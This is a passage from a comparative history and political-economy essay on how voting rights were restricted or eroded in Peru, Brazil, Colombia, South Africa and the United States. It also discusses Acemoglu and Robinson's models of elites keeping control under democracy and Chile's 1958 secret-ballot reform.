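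| Share of the national electorate | Lima | Cuzco |
|---|---|---|
| 1893 (electors) | 7.4% | 13.6% |
| 1899 (voters) | 13.6% | 7.5% |
| 1931 (voters) | 26.2% | 3.6% |

The next presidents all came from the coast and had close ties to export businesses, but seats in Congress still depended on provinces and total population. As in the American South, people who could not vote still counted towards their region's representation, and highland deputies needed few votes to win.

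Amending the constitution required approval by two successive legislatures. Both chambers passed the change in 1890, but the next legislature failed to confirm it, and it became law only in 1895. Entrenchment delayed the cut by a few years but could not prevent it, because most of the men who stood to lose the vote had no representatives of their own in Congress.

Supporters of the reform considered the danger of revolt and dismissed it. In 1891 the deputy Juan Pazos asked whether Indigenous Peruvians would really rise up over a right they had never used. Highland communities had rebelled and occupied estates during the previous decade, and some of these conflicts were still going on, yet Chiaramonti finds no mention of them in the debate. Pazos and his colleagues seem to have assumed that these communities would not fight for the vote as they had for land.

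His claim that Indigenous men had never voted was wrong, though later writers often repeated it. At least 30 of the 134 electors who met in one Cuzco province in 1834 were Indigenous. Chiaramonti also compares municipal voting rolls from the early 1890s in two mostly Indigenous districts of the Ayacucho region. Vischongo, probably still using the old rules, listed 389 men, of whom 80% were illiterate. Chuschi had more than twice the male population but listed only 18, almost certainly because it was applying a new law that required municipal voters to read and write. The rolls show how many men a reading test could remove, but not how many of the listed men voted or how freely.

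Illiterate Peruvians regained the vote under the constitution of 1979. Historians have not studied how Indigenous communities reacted to losing it.

### The explanation from inequality

The best-known comparative account of these rules traces them to the economies that Europeans built in the Americas. Engerman and Sokoloff, in *The Evolution of Suffrage Institutions in the New World*, argue that more unequal societies gave the vote to fewer people and extended it later. Sokoloff's own chapter under the same title explains why. Sugar was cheapest to grow on large slave plantations, so Brazil and the Caribbean developed a small rich elite and a large population without property. In Mexico and Peru, the Spanish crown granted land, mines and Indigenous labour to a few families. Large farms had little advantage in growing grain, so farms in the north stayed small and wealth was more even. Where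 wealth was concentrated, the elite could write voting laws that protected its position.

Literacy rules may have made this worse. If only people who can read may vote, every new school creates future voters, so an elite that fears those voters has a reason not to build schools.

Sokoloff compares voting laws with the share of the whole population that voted. Some of his figures are:

| Country | Mid-nineteenth century | Early twentieth century |
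|---|---|---|
| United States | 12.9% (1850) | 18.4% (1900) |
| Canada | 7.7% (1867) | 18.1% (1911) |
| Uruguay | no figure | 13.8% (1920) |
| Argentina | no figure | 9.0% (1916) |
| Chile | 1.6% (1869) | 4.4% (1920) |
| Brazil | no figure | 2.4% (1914) |

Uruguay and Argentina, which Sokoloff regards as more equal than their neighbours, had dropped literacy and wealth rules by these dates. The effect of a literacy rule is clearer in Chile, which abolished its reading test in 1874. Within a few years, the share of people voting more than tripled. Chile restored the test in 1885, and registration fell sharply. Illiterate Chileans did not regain the vote until 1970.

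Sokoloff's Brazilian figures begin in 1894, after the electorate was cut, which is a serious problem for this account. A million voters in 1872 would have been about 10% of Brazil's population, a larger share than in Canada at the time, although most of them chose only electors. He also lists Peru in 1875 as having both a wealth and a literacy requirement, although a man needed to satisfy only one condition. For Colombia he gives no figure before 1918, and he records no literacy or wealth rule for that year, even though the 1886 restriction was still in force. As a result, low turnout in these countries looks like a colonial inheritance, but in Brazil and Peru it was largely the result of recent laws.

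Aguilar and colleagues similarly object that New Granada, an unequal and racially mixed society, adopted universal male suffrage before almost every country in Europe.

Inequality may still help explain why exclusion lasted so long. It is less useful for explaining when exclusion began, because Brazil was at least as unequal in 1824, when it gave poor men a vote, as in 1881, when it took that vote away. Sokoloff himself calls his evidence a weak test.

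### Votes that belonged to somebody else

Historians of these countries focus more on who controlled poor men's votes. If a landlord, priest or village notable controlled those votes, a wide franchise favoured the patron with the most dependants and did not necessarily help the poor to tax the rich.

Rulers who controlled how people voted had no need to shrink the electorate. Juan Manuel de Rosas, who dominated Buenos Aires from 1829 to 1852, kept its broad franchise and staged regular elections to display his support. In Peru, by contrast, the coastal elite wanted to eliminate votes that highland notables controlled. Brazilian landowners controlled many votes but had grown tired of paying for them.

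This account fits the timing of the cuts better than inequality does. But reformers had an interest in describing the voters they removed as controlled by other men, as Portugal's republicans did in 1913. Chiaramonti thinks Indigenous electors in Peru understood the value of their votes and traded them for protection of their communities' interests. After 1895 most communities had much less to trade, just as railways and export estates were putting more pressure on their land and water.

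### Was there a promise to break?

| Cut | Vote first conceded under threat? | Situation at the time of the cut | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Granada, 1843 | No | Government had just won a civil war | Property and income rule |
| Colombia, 1863 and 1886 | Partly, but mainly through party competition | Civil wars had just ended | State rules, then a national constitution |
| Brazil, 1881 | No | No revolt by voters | Stricter proof of income, reading test for new voters |
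| Peru, 1895 | No | Some highland conflicts continued | Constitutional amendment |

These reversals provide little evidence about whether an elite that extends the vote out of fear can commit to keeping it. Brazil's emperor and Peru's founders did not give poor men the vote to stop a revolution, so the men who removed it were not breaking that kind of bargain. Colombia comes closest, but the unrest of 1849 to 1853 was only part of the reason for the grant, and a series of civil wars came between the grant and the restriction of 1886.

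The cases are more informative about Acemoglu and Robinson's claim that habit and organisation make a vote hard to withdraw. Poor Brazilians had been voting for more than fifty years by 1881, and Indigenous Peruvians for about seventy by 1895. Both groups lost the vote, so long use cannot be enough to protect it. French men kept theirs in 1874 after only a single generation. Most Brazilian and Peruvian voters took part through patrons, in elections where they chose only electors. They had no mass party like the one Saxony's workers kept after 1896, and few politicians had a reason to defend their vote when their patrons or their patrons' rivals wanted to end it.

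A literacy rule may also weaken opposition to itself, because individuals can escape it by learning to read. Peru's rolls grew from 108,597 men in 1899 to 389,854 in 1931 under the same reading test, partly because the population grew and more people learned to read. By 1931 a quarter of registered voters were Indigenous. Rural communities pressed the state for schools and sometimes organised their own. As people learned to read and gained the vote, the excluded group lost the members best able to write petitions and lead a campaign.

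## Legal safeguards tested: South Africa from 1910 and the United States from 1965

In Peru, a rule that two legislatures had to approve any constitutional change delayed the reading test by about five years. South Africa had a stricter rule, written specifically to protect voting rights. From 1910, Parliament could not take the vote from people in the Cape Province because of their race unless two-thirds of its members agreed. In 1965 the United States tried outside enforcement instead, with a law that gave federal officials and judges power over how Southern states ran elections. Each protection lasted for decades. Then a South African government enlarged one house of Parliament to get a two-thirds majority, and the US Supreme Court struck down or narrowed the main parts of the 1965 law.

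### The Cape vote and the two-thirds clause

The Cape Colony's constitution of 1853 gave the vote to men of any race who occupied property worth £25 or earned £50 a year. Fear of revolt was part of the reason. In 1852, while some of the colony's Khoikhoi were in armed rebellion, the attorney general, William Porter, said he would rather meet a Khoikhoi man at the hustings than in the wilds with a gun on his shoulder. The colonists also wanted self-government. *The Story of the Coloured Vote, and the Myth of "Cape Liberalism"* (Ausi, 1956), a polemical history by an opponent of apartheid, recounts that Britain had long refused it, partly on the ground that white settlers would oppress everyone else. A vote open to all races removed that objection.

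Cape politicians began to weaken the Black vote in the 1880s, after the colony annexed the Transkei and the number of Black voters rose fast. Like the Southern states, they used rules that did not mention race. An 1887 law stopped men from qualifying to vote through land that a tribe held in common. An 1892 law raised the property requirement to £75 and made voters write their names and occupations. Ausi quotes James Rose-Innes, a liberal who voted for the 1892 law, as trusting it would "neutralise the Native votes".

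In 1909 the British Parliament passed the South Africa Act, which joined the Cape to three colonies where almost all voters were white men. Each colony kept its own voting rules. Under section 35, a bill that disqualified Cape voters by race had to pass at a joint sitting of the House of Assembly and the Senate, with two-thirds of the total membership in favour. Section 152 required the same majority to change section 35, so a government could not first repeal section 35 by an ordinary majority.

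British ministers doubted that anyone would ever test the safeguard. In the Commons debate (Hansard, 1909), the colonial under-secretary, Colonel Seely, said he had found no precedent for disenfranchising a whole race. Sir Gilbert Parker agreed that "the franchise once given is never taken away" and gave the United States as his example, although Georgia had voted in 1908 to disenfranchise most of its Black citizens.

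Ramsay MacDonald, a future prime minister, called the clause "no safeguard at all". He calculated that if the members from the other three provinces voted together, they would need only nine Cape members to join them. He also quoted Jan Smuts, who had helped to negotiate the constitution, as telling South Africans that the clause was "not a powerful check; perhaps it was no check at all".

According to *Responsible government in the Dominions*, any such bill would also need the British Crown's specific approval, and Lord Crewe, who introduced the Act in the House of Lords, indicated that the Crown might refuse. MacDonald thought the two-thirds rule would undermine this safeguard, because ministers would say that a bill with such wide support deserved respect. Another member, R. W. Essex, proposed requiring two-thirds of the Cape's own representatives instead, which would have given the veto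 to politicians who depended at least partly on Black and Coloured votes. (Coloured was the official South African term for people of mixed ancestry.) But the government had already decided to accept no amendments.

### 1936: a real two-thirds majority

J. B. M. Hertzog, who became prime minister in 1924, introduced a bill in 1926 to end the Black vote in the Cape. A later version went to a joint sitting of Parliament in 1929 and fell short of a two-thirds majority. Hertzog then sent the question to a committee drawn from both houses and all parties, where two segregationists from the opposition did much of the drafting. In 1934 his party merged with most of Smuts's opposition party.

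Meanwhile, Parliament reduced the weight of the Cape's Black and Coloured voters by ordinary law. In 1930 it gave the vote to white women only, and in 1931 it abolished the property and education tests for white men only. Neither change needed a two-thirds majority, because neither removed anyone from the rolls. The Statute of Westminster of 1931 freed the South African Parliament from British control, which ended any real prospect that London would refuse its laws.

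In April 1936 the joint sitting passed Hertzog's bill by 169 votes to 11, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Native Franchise* (1936). The bill moved Black voters in the Cape to a separate roll, from which they could elect three white members of the Assembly. The interior minister, J. H. Hofmeyr, voted against his own government, saying it was interfering with a franchise that people had used without abuse for 80 years. MacDonald had feared that nine Cape members would defect. The Cape had more than 50 members and the bill drew only 11 opposing votes, so most Cape members must have supported it or stayed away.

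The clause had delayed Hertzog by ten years and forced him to build a broad white coalition. Once he had that coalition, the clause gave Black voters no further protection. One of them challenged the law. In *Ndlwana v. Hofmeyr* (1937), the country's highest court, the Appellate Division, ruled that Parliament was sovereign and that judges could not question how it had passed an Act. The court did not need so broad a ruling to uphold this law, which had met the two-thirds requirement. The next government made use of the ruling.

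### 1951 and 1952: the courts enforce the clause

The National Party won the election of 1948 on a programme of apartheid, with 79 of 153 seats. It wanted Coloured voters off the Cape's common roll, partly because it believed in white supremacy and partly because their votes could swing several seats to the opposition United Party. It did not have a two-thirds majority, so in 1951 it relied on *Ndlwana* and passed the Separate Representation of Voters Act by simple majorities in each house. The Act moved Coloured voters to a separate roll to elect four members of their own.

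Four Coloured voters sued. In *Harris v. Minister of the Interior*, in March 1952, all five judges of the Appellate Division held the Act void. The government had made three arguments:

1. Nobody had lost a vote, since Coloured people could still vote separately. The court called this untenable.
2. The Statute of Westminster allowed South Africa's Parliament to change any British law, including the South Africa Act, by simple majority. The judges replied that "Parliament" meant the body that the South Africa Act had set up. For this purpose, that body was a joint sitting with a two-thirds majority. Two houses voting separately did not count as Parliament at all.
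3. *Ndlwana* had settled the matter. The court overruled it, because the judges in that case had not heard argument on the main question.

Under the second answer, which is the important one, Parliament could do anything, and the two-thirds rule was part of the definition of Parliament.

The prime minister, D. F. Malan, announced the same day that he would not accept the decision. His government then created a High Court of Parliament, which consisted of every member of both houses and could overturn such judgments by simple majority. Horrell records in *A Survey of Race Relations in South Africa, 1951–1952* that only National Party members attended, because the other parties boycotted it. In August they reversed *Harris*. On 13 November the Appellate Division unanimously struck down the new court, reasoning that it was only Parliament under another name.

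The government gave way temporarily because it faced a general election in 1953. If officials ran the Cape elections on segregated rolls, the courts could invalidate the results and the government's own claim to office. Coloured voters voted on the common roll as before, and the National Party still increased its total to 94 of 156 seats.

### 1955 and 1956: the government makes its own two-thirds

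In September 1953 Malan tried to pass the measure lawfully at a joint sitting and fell 16 votes short, according to the newspaper report *Cape Voting Bill*. Further attempts to win over opposition members failed. His successor, J. G. Strijdom, found a gap in the clause. It did not protect the size of the Senate or the number of judges, so a simple majority could change both, as liberalism.co.za's *Constitutional Crisis (1951-1955)* explains.

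The government first increased the Appellate Division from five judges to eleven for constitutional cases. The Senate Act of 1955 then raised the number of senators from 48 to 89, and the number the government could nominate from eight to sixteen. It also gave the larger provinces more senators and let the majority party in each province choose all of its senators, replacing proportional voting. The National Party's senators rose from 26 to 77. The Senate approved the change by 24 votes to 15, according to The Press's *Senate Bill Passed* (1955).

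The Act gave the government slightly more votes than it needed in a joint sitting. Before the Act, with 94 Assembly members and 26 senators, it had about 120 votes and needed at least 136. With 77 senators, it had about 171 and needed roughly 165. When the joint sitting met in February 1956, it defeated an opposition amendment by 170 votes to 65, according to The Press' *Mixed-Blood Voters* (1956). It then revived the 1951 law and repealed the protection for the Cape franchise. Parliament kept one entrenched clause, which guaranteed the equality of English and Afrikaans.

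The United Party went back to court on behalf of two Coloured voters. This time the Appellate Division ruled for the government, ten to one. Horrell reports in *A Survey of Race Relations in South Africa, 1955–1956* that the Chief Justice found both of Parliament's steps lawful, because the Senate Act took nobody's vote away and the later Act had the required two-thirds majority. Justice Oliver Schreiner dissented, arguing that a Senate the government had put together only to supply that majority was not a house of Parliament within the meaning of the clause.

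Schreiner's view seems the better one. In 1952 the court had refused to treat a committee of politicians as a court just because Parliament called it one, and it could have applied the same reasoning to the new Senate in 1956. But his test would have required judges to decide when a legislature had changed its own membership for an improper reason, and the South Africa Act expressly allowed Parliament to change the Senate. His father, the former Cape premier W. P. Schreiner, had campaigned against the two-thirds clause in 1909 as a trap.

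### What the delay was worth

The clause delayed the National Party by about five years, and Coloured voters kept their place on the common roll for one more general election. They were a small group by then. Ausi puts their number in the Cape at 47,849 in 1953, about 8% of the province's electorate.

The government won after two defeats in court, failed joint sittings and years of protest, but the National Party lost no election as a result. Thirteen lecturers at the University of Pretoria, all supporters of the party, signed a petition against the enlarged Senate, according to South African History Online. White women wearing black sashes stood in silence wherever ministers appeared.

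Much of the white opposition also had its own interests to protect. English speakers feared that a government able to ignore the franchise clause could ignore the language clause too. In 1952 a crowd that one newspaper put at 35,000 met in Durban to demand a new national convention, and people in Natal talked of leaving the Union. Coloured voters gained strong allies because their right to vote had the same protection as the English language. But those allies never had enough votes in Parliament to protect the franchise clause against a redesigned Senate.

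The separate roll did not last either. Opponents had warned in 1952 that it was a first step towards ending Coloured representation altogether. A 1968 law abolished the four seats and offered a council with limited powers in their place. An opposition speaker in South African Hansard (1968) conceded that only about 33,000 Coloured people were on the roll by then. A 1959 law had already abolished the seats that Black voters received in 1936.

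### How the Voting Rights Act worked

Black Americans already had a strongly entrenched right to vote under the Fifteenth Amendment, but they lacked someone to enforce it. Federal lawyers had sued Southern registrars one county at a time, and officials who lost a case could adopt a new rule and start again. In March 1965 Alabama state troopers beat voting-rights marchers at Selma. Congress passed the Voting Rights Act that August.

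The Act identified its targets with a formula. It covered any state or county that had used a literacy test or similar device in November 1964 and where fewer than half of adults had registered or voted in that year's presidential election. This took in Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana, Mississippi, South Carolina, Virginia and about 40 counties in North Carolina. Three things followed for these places:

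- They could no longer use their tests.
- The US attorney general could send federal examiners to register voters directly, and observers to watch the polls.
- They could not change any voting rule without advance approval, known as preclearance, from the attorney general or a federal court in Washington. The state had to show that the change was not discriminatory in purpose or effect.

Under preclearance, Alabama had to justify a new voting rule before it took effect, whereas Jackson Giles in 1903 had to challenge rules already in force. The federal government also took on the supervision that the Supreme Court had declined to provide in his case.

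The US Commission on Civil Rights, a federal agency, published these estimates of Black registration in 1968:

| State | Before the Act | 1967 |
|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | 6.7% | 59.8% |
| Alabama | 19.3% | 51.6% |
| Georgia | 27.4% | 52.6% |
| Louisiana | 31.6% | 58.9% |
| South Carolina | 37.3% | 51.2% |
| Virginia | 38.3% | 55.6% |
| North Carolina | 46.8% | 51.3% |

The Act caused only part of the rise. Civil rights groups also ran registration drives, and the Supreme Court abolished poll taxes in state elections in 1966. But the rise was fastest where the old rules had been harshest. Mississippi's rate rose about ninefold in under three years.

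The votes also brought state funding. *Valuing the Vote* (2014), by Elizabeth Cascio and Ebonya Washington, uses a triple-difference design to compare Southern states that had used literacy tests with those that had not, in the years around 1965. In the former literacy-test states, heavily Black counties saw larger increases in turnout and in the funds they received from state governments. Naidu had found that Black schools lost resources when Black citizens lost the vote. Together, these studies are good evidence for part of Acemoglu and Robinson's argument, that a working vote gives people a claim on public spending.

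When white officials in Southern states could no longer deny ballots to Black citizens, they used district maps and at-large elections to make those ballots count for little, as described in Equal Justice Initiative's *Supreme Court Undermines Black Political Participation in Devastating Ruling* (2026). In an at-large election, a whole city or county votes for every seat, so a white majority can win them all. Preclearance stopped many such changes. In 1982 Congress also strengthened Section 2 of the Act, which applies across the country and has no expiry date. Voters could now win by showing that a rule or map left minority voters with less opportunity to elect the representatives they wanted, without having to prove that officials meant to discriminate.

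Preclearance was temporary. Congress first enacted it for five years and renewed it in 1970, 1975, 1982 and 2006. The last renewal was for 25 years and passed the Senate unanimously.

### Three Supreme Court decisions

Despite that near-unanimity, the Supreme Court struck down the coverage formula by five votes to four in *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress was still singling out states on the basis of conditions from the 1960s and 1970s. He noted that in 2012 Black turnout had exceeded white turnout in five of the six states that the Act originally covered in full. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote in dissent that the decision was like throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because one is not getting wet.

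The Court left the preclearance requirement in the statute, but without a formula it applied almost nowhere. Texas announced within hours that it would enforce a voter identification law that a federal court had blocked under the Act. Congress could write a new formula. The House passed one in 2021, but supporters could not overcome a filibuster in the Senate, the same obstacle that had stopped the Lodge bill in 1891.

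Section 2 remained, but plaintiffs could use it only after a rule was in force, and they bore the burden of proof. *Brnovich v. Democratic National Committee* (2021) made that burden heavier. The case concerned Arizona's practice of discarding ballots cast in the wrong precinct. In 2016 this affected just over 1% of minority voters who voted on election day and about 0.5% of other voters. The Court upheld the practice by six votes to three. It told judges to consider, among other things, the absolute size of the gap between racial groups, whether the rule was common in 1982, and how strong the state's reasons were.

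*Louisiana v. Callais*, decided on 29 April 2026, concerned Louisiana's congressional map. After a federal court found that an earlier map violated the Act, the state drew a second majority-Black district, a "snake" more than 200 miles long in Roberts's description. Voters who described themselves as "non African American" sued, and the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the new map was an unconstitutional racial gerrymander. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Act had not required a second such district, so complying with it could not justify the state's use of race. JURIST's *Divided Supreme Court affirms Louisiana gerrymander ruling* (2026) reports that the decision also replaced the legal framework courts had used in these cases for four decades.

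Commentators disagree about how much of Section 2 survives. The Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court strikes down race-based redistricting map in Louisiana* (2026) reported that the Court had stopped short of gutting it. An analysis in Just Security argues that the Court reduced the 1982 text to a restatement of what the Constitution already forbids. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in her dissent, quoted by NOTUS, that states could now "systematically dilute minority citizens' voting power". The Examiner's description is formally correct, because Section 2 is still law, but what states did next supports the critics.

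Within a month, on 29 May, Louisiana passed a map that removed a majority-Black district and gave Republicans another seat, according to PBS News' *Louisiana passes new congressional map to eliminate majority-Black district* (2026). In Mississippi, Black plaintiffs had won a case that was due to bring special elections for the state supreme court under a fairer map. Bedillion (2026) reports in *How the U.S. Supreme Court Erased a Key Voting Rights Win* that *Callais* undid that victory. By June the fight over maps seemed likely to spread to state legislatures and city councils, according to AP's *First came Congress. Now a national redistricting battle may turn to statehouses* (2026).

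Thirteen years after *Shelby County*, Congress had still not replaced the coverage formula. *The Supreme Court has left limited alternatives for protecting minority voting rights* (Wang, 2026) lists state voting rights acts and the redistricting choices of Democratic-led states among the few protections left. These offer little to Black voters in states whose governments oppose such measures. The Court's later ruling may not have its full effect on Congress until 2028, because it came after most candidates had filed for the 2026 elections.

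### Are the new rules like the old ones?

Studies of Black turnout after *Shelby County* have had mixed results. Kyle Raze, in *Voting Rights and the Resilience of Black Turnout* (2022), found that the decision did not widen the gap between Black and white turnout in the states it freed from preclearance. A 2024 report by Kevin Morris and Coryn Grange for the Brennan Center, a voting-rights organisation, found that the gap grew faster in formerly covered places than elsewhere. Their data run to 2022, later than Raze's, so the effect may have taken time to appear. Campaigners may also have worked harder to get people to the polls, in which case steady turnout would hide a burden on voters.

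Desmond Ang's *Do 40-Year-Old Facts Still Matter?* (2019) suggests that slow effects are plausible. Ang found that preclearance raised long-run turnout by four to eight percentage points in places that came under it in 1975.

Even the higher estimates are small compared with those for 1890 to 1908, and nothing since 2013 has had nearly as large an effect as Mississippi's constitution. Enrico Cantoni and Vincent Pons found in *Strict ID Laws Don't Stop Voters* (2021) that identification laws between 2008 and 2018 had no significant negative effect on registration or turnout, overall or for any racial group. On this evidence, calling such laws a return to the era of the poll tax overstates their effect.

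The argument is limited because the rules that researchers can study are mostly those that courts allowed to stand. North Carolina passed a broad package of restrictions weeks after *Shelby County*, and in 2016 a federal appeals court struck down its main provisions because they targeted Black voters "with almost surgical precision". The surviving rules are therefore mild partly because of legal protections that have since weakened.

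Turnout is also the wrong measure for *Callais*. A Black voter in Baton Rouge can register, vote and have her ballot counted honestly in a district drawn so that her preferred candidate will lose. This is closer to capture than to blocking. It resembles Prussia's three-class franchise more than Mississippi's understanding clause, although Louisiana, unlike Prussia, gives every ballot the same formal weight.

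### What each safeguard depended on

South Africa's clause protected voters only while the government could not assemble two-thirds of Parliament and judges were willing to enforce the rule. The judges did so in 1952. But the clause could not protect anyone against a broad white coalition, as in 1936, and it left the government free to decide who sat in Parliament. If the South Africa Act had entrenched the composition of the Senate, Strijdom would have had to win over opposition members or defy the courts openly.

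The Voting Rights Act depended on institutions that white Southern politicians did not control. Congress had to renew preclearance, the Justice Department had to enforce it, and the Supreme Court had to uphold it. For almost fifty years all three did so. Relying on these institutions made the Act far more effective than the Fifteenth Amendment had been on its own, but it also let five justices disable preclearance while both parties in Congress still supported it. After that, supporters had to pass a new law to restore it, which a minority in the Senate could block.

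The protected voters did not hold the veto themselves in either country. Black men in Maryland had come closer because they could vote in the referendums. Essex's 1909 amendment would have moved South Africa somewhat closer to this by leaving the decision to the Cape's representatives. But it probably would not have saved Black voters in 1936, because so few of those representatives opposed the bill.

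## How elites keep control when the vote survives

In the model that Acemoglu and Robinson published in 2000, the poor win the vote, set the tax they want and keep both for good. The model doesn't cover cases where officials count votes honestly but the votes change little. Acemoglu and Robinson later revised the theory twice, first to let elites overthrow democracy, and then to let them leave the vote in place and spend money to get the results they want.

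### Coups, and promises that voters cannot keep

In *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001), Acemoglu and Robinson model a society where the poor can win the vote by threatening revolution, but the rich can later retake power in a coup. A coup destroys some of the rich's wealth, though less in a recession, when they have less to lose. The rich weigh that loss against the taxes they would pay if democracy continued.

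Inequality raises those taxes. In the earlier example, voters take 10 a period, which costs the rich 100 in all at a discount factor of 0.9. If a coup costs them 60, they gain by mounting one. In a more equal country, voters might take only 4 a period. Democracy then costs the rich 40, which is less than the cost of a coup, so they don't mount one.

Voters who fear a coup would like to prevent it by cutting taxes on the rich. But once the recession ends and the threat passes, they have a strong incentive to raise taxes again, and the rich can foresee this. A single year without tax reduces the cost of democracy to the rich from 100 to 90, which is still more than 60. The voters face the same commitment problem that the elite faced before democracy. Very unequal countries may therefore swing between democracy and dictatorship, because inequality increases what the poor can gain from a revolution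 and what the rich can gain from a coup.

This explains why a vote won under threat might not last, but few of the reversals described so far were coups. Southern planters had regained much of their control over Black workers well before Mississippi rewrote its constitution in 1890.

### Elites who buy back what the law took away

In *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions* (2006; final version 2008), Acemoglu and Robinson tried to explain why major legal changes in the South made so little difference in practice. Slavery ended and Black men gained the vote, yet large plantations worked by cheap, uneducated labour lasted until the middle of the twentieth century.

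The model has a few landowners and a large number of workers. They are in conflict over wages. Either landowners compete for workers, or they use law and force to hold wages down to what a worker could earn on his own. Every period runs as follows:

1. Each landowner decides how much to spend on de facto power, for instance on lobbying, bribes or hired gunmen. One unit of money buys *φ* units of power.
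2. Chance determines the citizens' strength, *ω*. Landowners have to spend before they know it, because nobody can predict how well a large crowd will organise.
3. If the country is a democracy, the citizens get a fixed extra amount of power, *η*. This represents their de jure power and the help that political parties give them in organising.
4. The stronger side sets the wage rule for this period and decides whether the next one will be democratic.

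Citizens spend nothing because there are so many of them that no single contribution would matter. Landowners are also tempted to let others pay, but there are few enough of them that each one's money makes a difference.

Let *Z* be the landowners' total spending. Outside democracy they win if *φZ* is at least *ω*, and in a democracy they win if *φZ* − *η* is at least *ω*. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that *ω* is no greater than *x*, and let *f*(*x*) be how much that probability rises with one more unit of power. Let *G* be what winning is worth to one landowner, which is this period's gain from low wages plus the present value of avoiding democracy next period. *G* is the same in both regimes because the winner gets the same things in either.

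A landowner keeps spending until one more unit of money brings in exactly one unit of expected gain:

*φ* × *f*(*φZ*) × *G* = 1 outside democracy

*φ* × *f*(*φZ* − *η*) × *G* = 1 in a democracy

Since *φ* and *G* are the same in both lines, *f* must be the same too. In the relevant range, *f* falls steadily as power rises, so the quantities in brackets must also be equal. Landowners in a democracy therefore spend *η*/*φ* more in total, which exactly cancels the citizens' legal advantage. The landowners' chance of winning and the likelihood of low wages do not change. Acemoglu and Robinson call this result invariance.

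### An example with two landowners

These figures are again invented. Low wages are worth 91 a period to each of two landowners, the discount factor is 0.9, one unit of money buys one unit of power, and democracy adds 20 to the citizens' side. (The citizens' own strength follows an exponential distribution with a minimum of about −25 and a mean of about 25.)

| | Spent by each landowner | Total spent, minus the citizens' legal advantage | Landowners' chance of winning | Gain to a landowner from spending one more unit |
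|---|---|---|---|---|
| No democracy | 5 | 10 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Democracy, same spending | 5 | −10 | 25% | 1.5 |
| Democracy, after they adjust | 15 | 10 | 50% | 1.0 |

Each landowner spends 10 more in a democracy. Avoiding democracy next period is therefore worth 10 to him, or 9 today, and winning is worth 91 + 9 = 100. If the landowners kept their spending at 5 when democracy arrived, one more unit of spending would bring in 1.5, so they raise their spending until one more unit brings in only 1. Workers get competitive wages half the time whether or not they can vote.

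Landowners spend more and win more often when cheap labour is worth more to them. They also win more often when there are fewer of them, because each has less reason to leave the spending to others.

Making democracy stronger, by raising *η* from 20 to 24, slightly increases the landowners' chance of winning, to about 51%, because democracy now costs them more and they fight harder to avoid it. But if *η* is very large, democracy can also become permanent, because each landowner expects the others to spend nothing and sees no point in spending alone. The model therefore gives some support to reforms that greatly increase citizens' power at once, but little to modest ones.

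### When the offset is incomplete

Acemoglu and Robinson regard exact invariance as a special case, because it holds only if money buys as much power in a democracy as it does elsewhere. Courts, honest police or a free press can make bribery and violence less effective. If money buys 20% less power in a democracy, the landowners in the example win about 43% of the time there and about 54% of the time outside it. Democracy is then more likely to follow a democracy than a dictatorship.

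Invariance also requires landowners to be able to cut wages as soon as they regain control. If a democratic government has passed protections that take time to undo, regaining control is worth less to landowners at first, so they spend too little to cancel the citizens' advantage. But the prospect of such protections also gives landowners in a nondemocratic state a stronger reason to prevent democracy.

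The exact result also requires the model to assume that democracy adds a fixed amount to citizens' power and that money buys power at a constant rate. Under other assumptions, elites still offset at least part of the power the law gives citizens.

Acemoglu and Robinson use these exceptions to explain why the Southern system broke down after the Second World War. By the end of the 1950s, machines picked half the crop in the main cotton states, and large numbers of Black workers had left the region. Planters had less to gain from controlling labour just as the civil rights movement and federal law made that control harder. This explanation is plausible, but it was made with the outcome already known. Acemoglu and Robinson say that their historical cases illustrate the model and do not test it.

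### A captured democracy

In the versions described so far, the winner controls both wages and the constitution. Acemoglu and Robinson then assume that changing the political system takes more power than changing the wage rule. Landowners who win narrowly in a democracy can therefore hold wages down but have to leave elections in place, while citizens who win narrowly outside democracy get better wages but still can't vote.

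If changing the political system takes 30 more units of power in the example, landowners impose low wages in about 56% of democratic periods but are strong enough to abolish the vote in only 20%. In the other 36%, people keep the vote but landowners still impose low wages.

Outside democracy, landowners impose low wages about 49% of the time, so workers do slightly worse with the vote than without it. Landowners outside democracy have less reason to spend, because they can lose a round and still keep their regime (about 45% of the time in this example). In a democracy, extra spending improves their chances of abolishing the vote as well as of getting low wages. Wages alone would not lead citizens to choose democracy, so Acemoglu and Robinson have to assume that citizens also value it for other reasons.

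The claim that workers do worse in a democracy is fragile because it depends on an assumption about how the citizens' strength varies. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that without this assumption, low wages may be no more common in democracies than elsewhere. The more modest conclusion, that a democracy can last a long time while often serving the elite, requires much weaker assumptions.

Colombia continued to hold elections while assassins attacked the Unión Patriótica, a left-wing party. The party won 14 seats in the national Congress in 1986, but by 1988 the killings had effectively destroyed it. Amnesty International reported that the assassins had killed more than 500 members, including a former presidential candidate and four members of Congress, and soldiers and officials were probably involved.

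### Chile before and after the secret ballot

Chile is a better test than Colombia or the South, because landowners there lost one means of control on a known date. Until 1958 each party issued its own ballot papers. A voter had to ask for the one he wanted, which made it easy to find out how he had voted. Many workers on the large estates of the Central Valley were *inquilinos*, tenants with long-term jobs that often passed from father to son. Only literate people could vote, so landowners taught their tenants to sign their names, registered them and went with them to the polls.

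Baland and Robinson (2008), in *Land and Power*, explain why landowners could control these votes more easily than parties could. A tenant's place on the estate was worth more than anything he could find elsewhere. Suppose it was worth 50 more, a party would pay him 20 for his vote, and voting as he pleased was worth 10 to him. If he disobeyed the landowner, he would gain 30 and lose 50. The landowner could therefore decide how the tenant voted without paying him anything extra, and trade the vote to a party for money, office or favourable policies.

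A law of 31 May 1958 replaced the party papers with a single official ballot that listed every party. Baland and Robinson think President Carlos Ibáñez probably backed it as a gamble, to disrupt the established parties. They compared the congressional elections of 1957 and 1965 in 246 municipalities. Support for the two main right-wing parties fell by 16.2 percentage points in those with relatively few tenants and by 30.3 points in those with more. In the province of Colchagua, their support fell from 70.2% to 22.5%. By 1965, having many tenants no longer made a municipality more likely to vote for the right.

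The result is less precise when Baland and Robinson allow each province its own trend, and it is only partly visible in the 1961 election. Voter registration also grew quickly, and nobody recorded how many of the registered voters were tenants. Still, the pattern holds under most of the assumptions they try, and it would be hard to explain if tenants had been voting freely before 1958.

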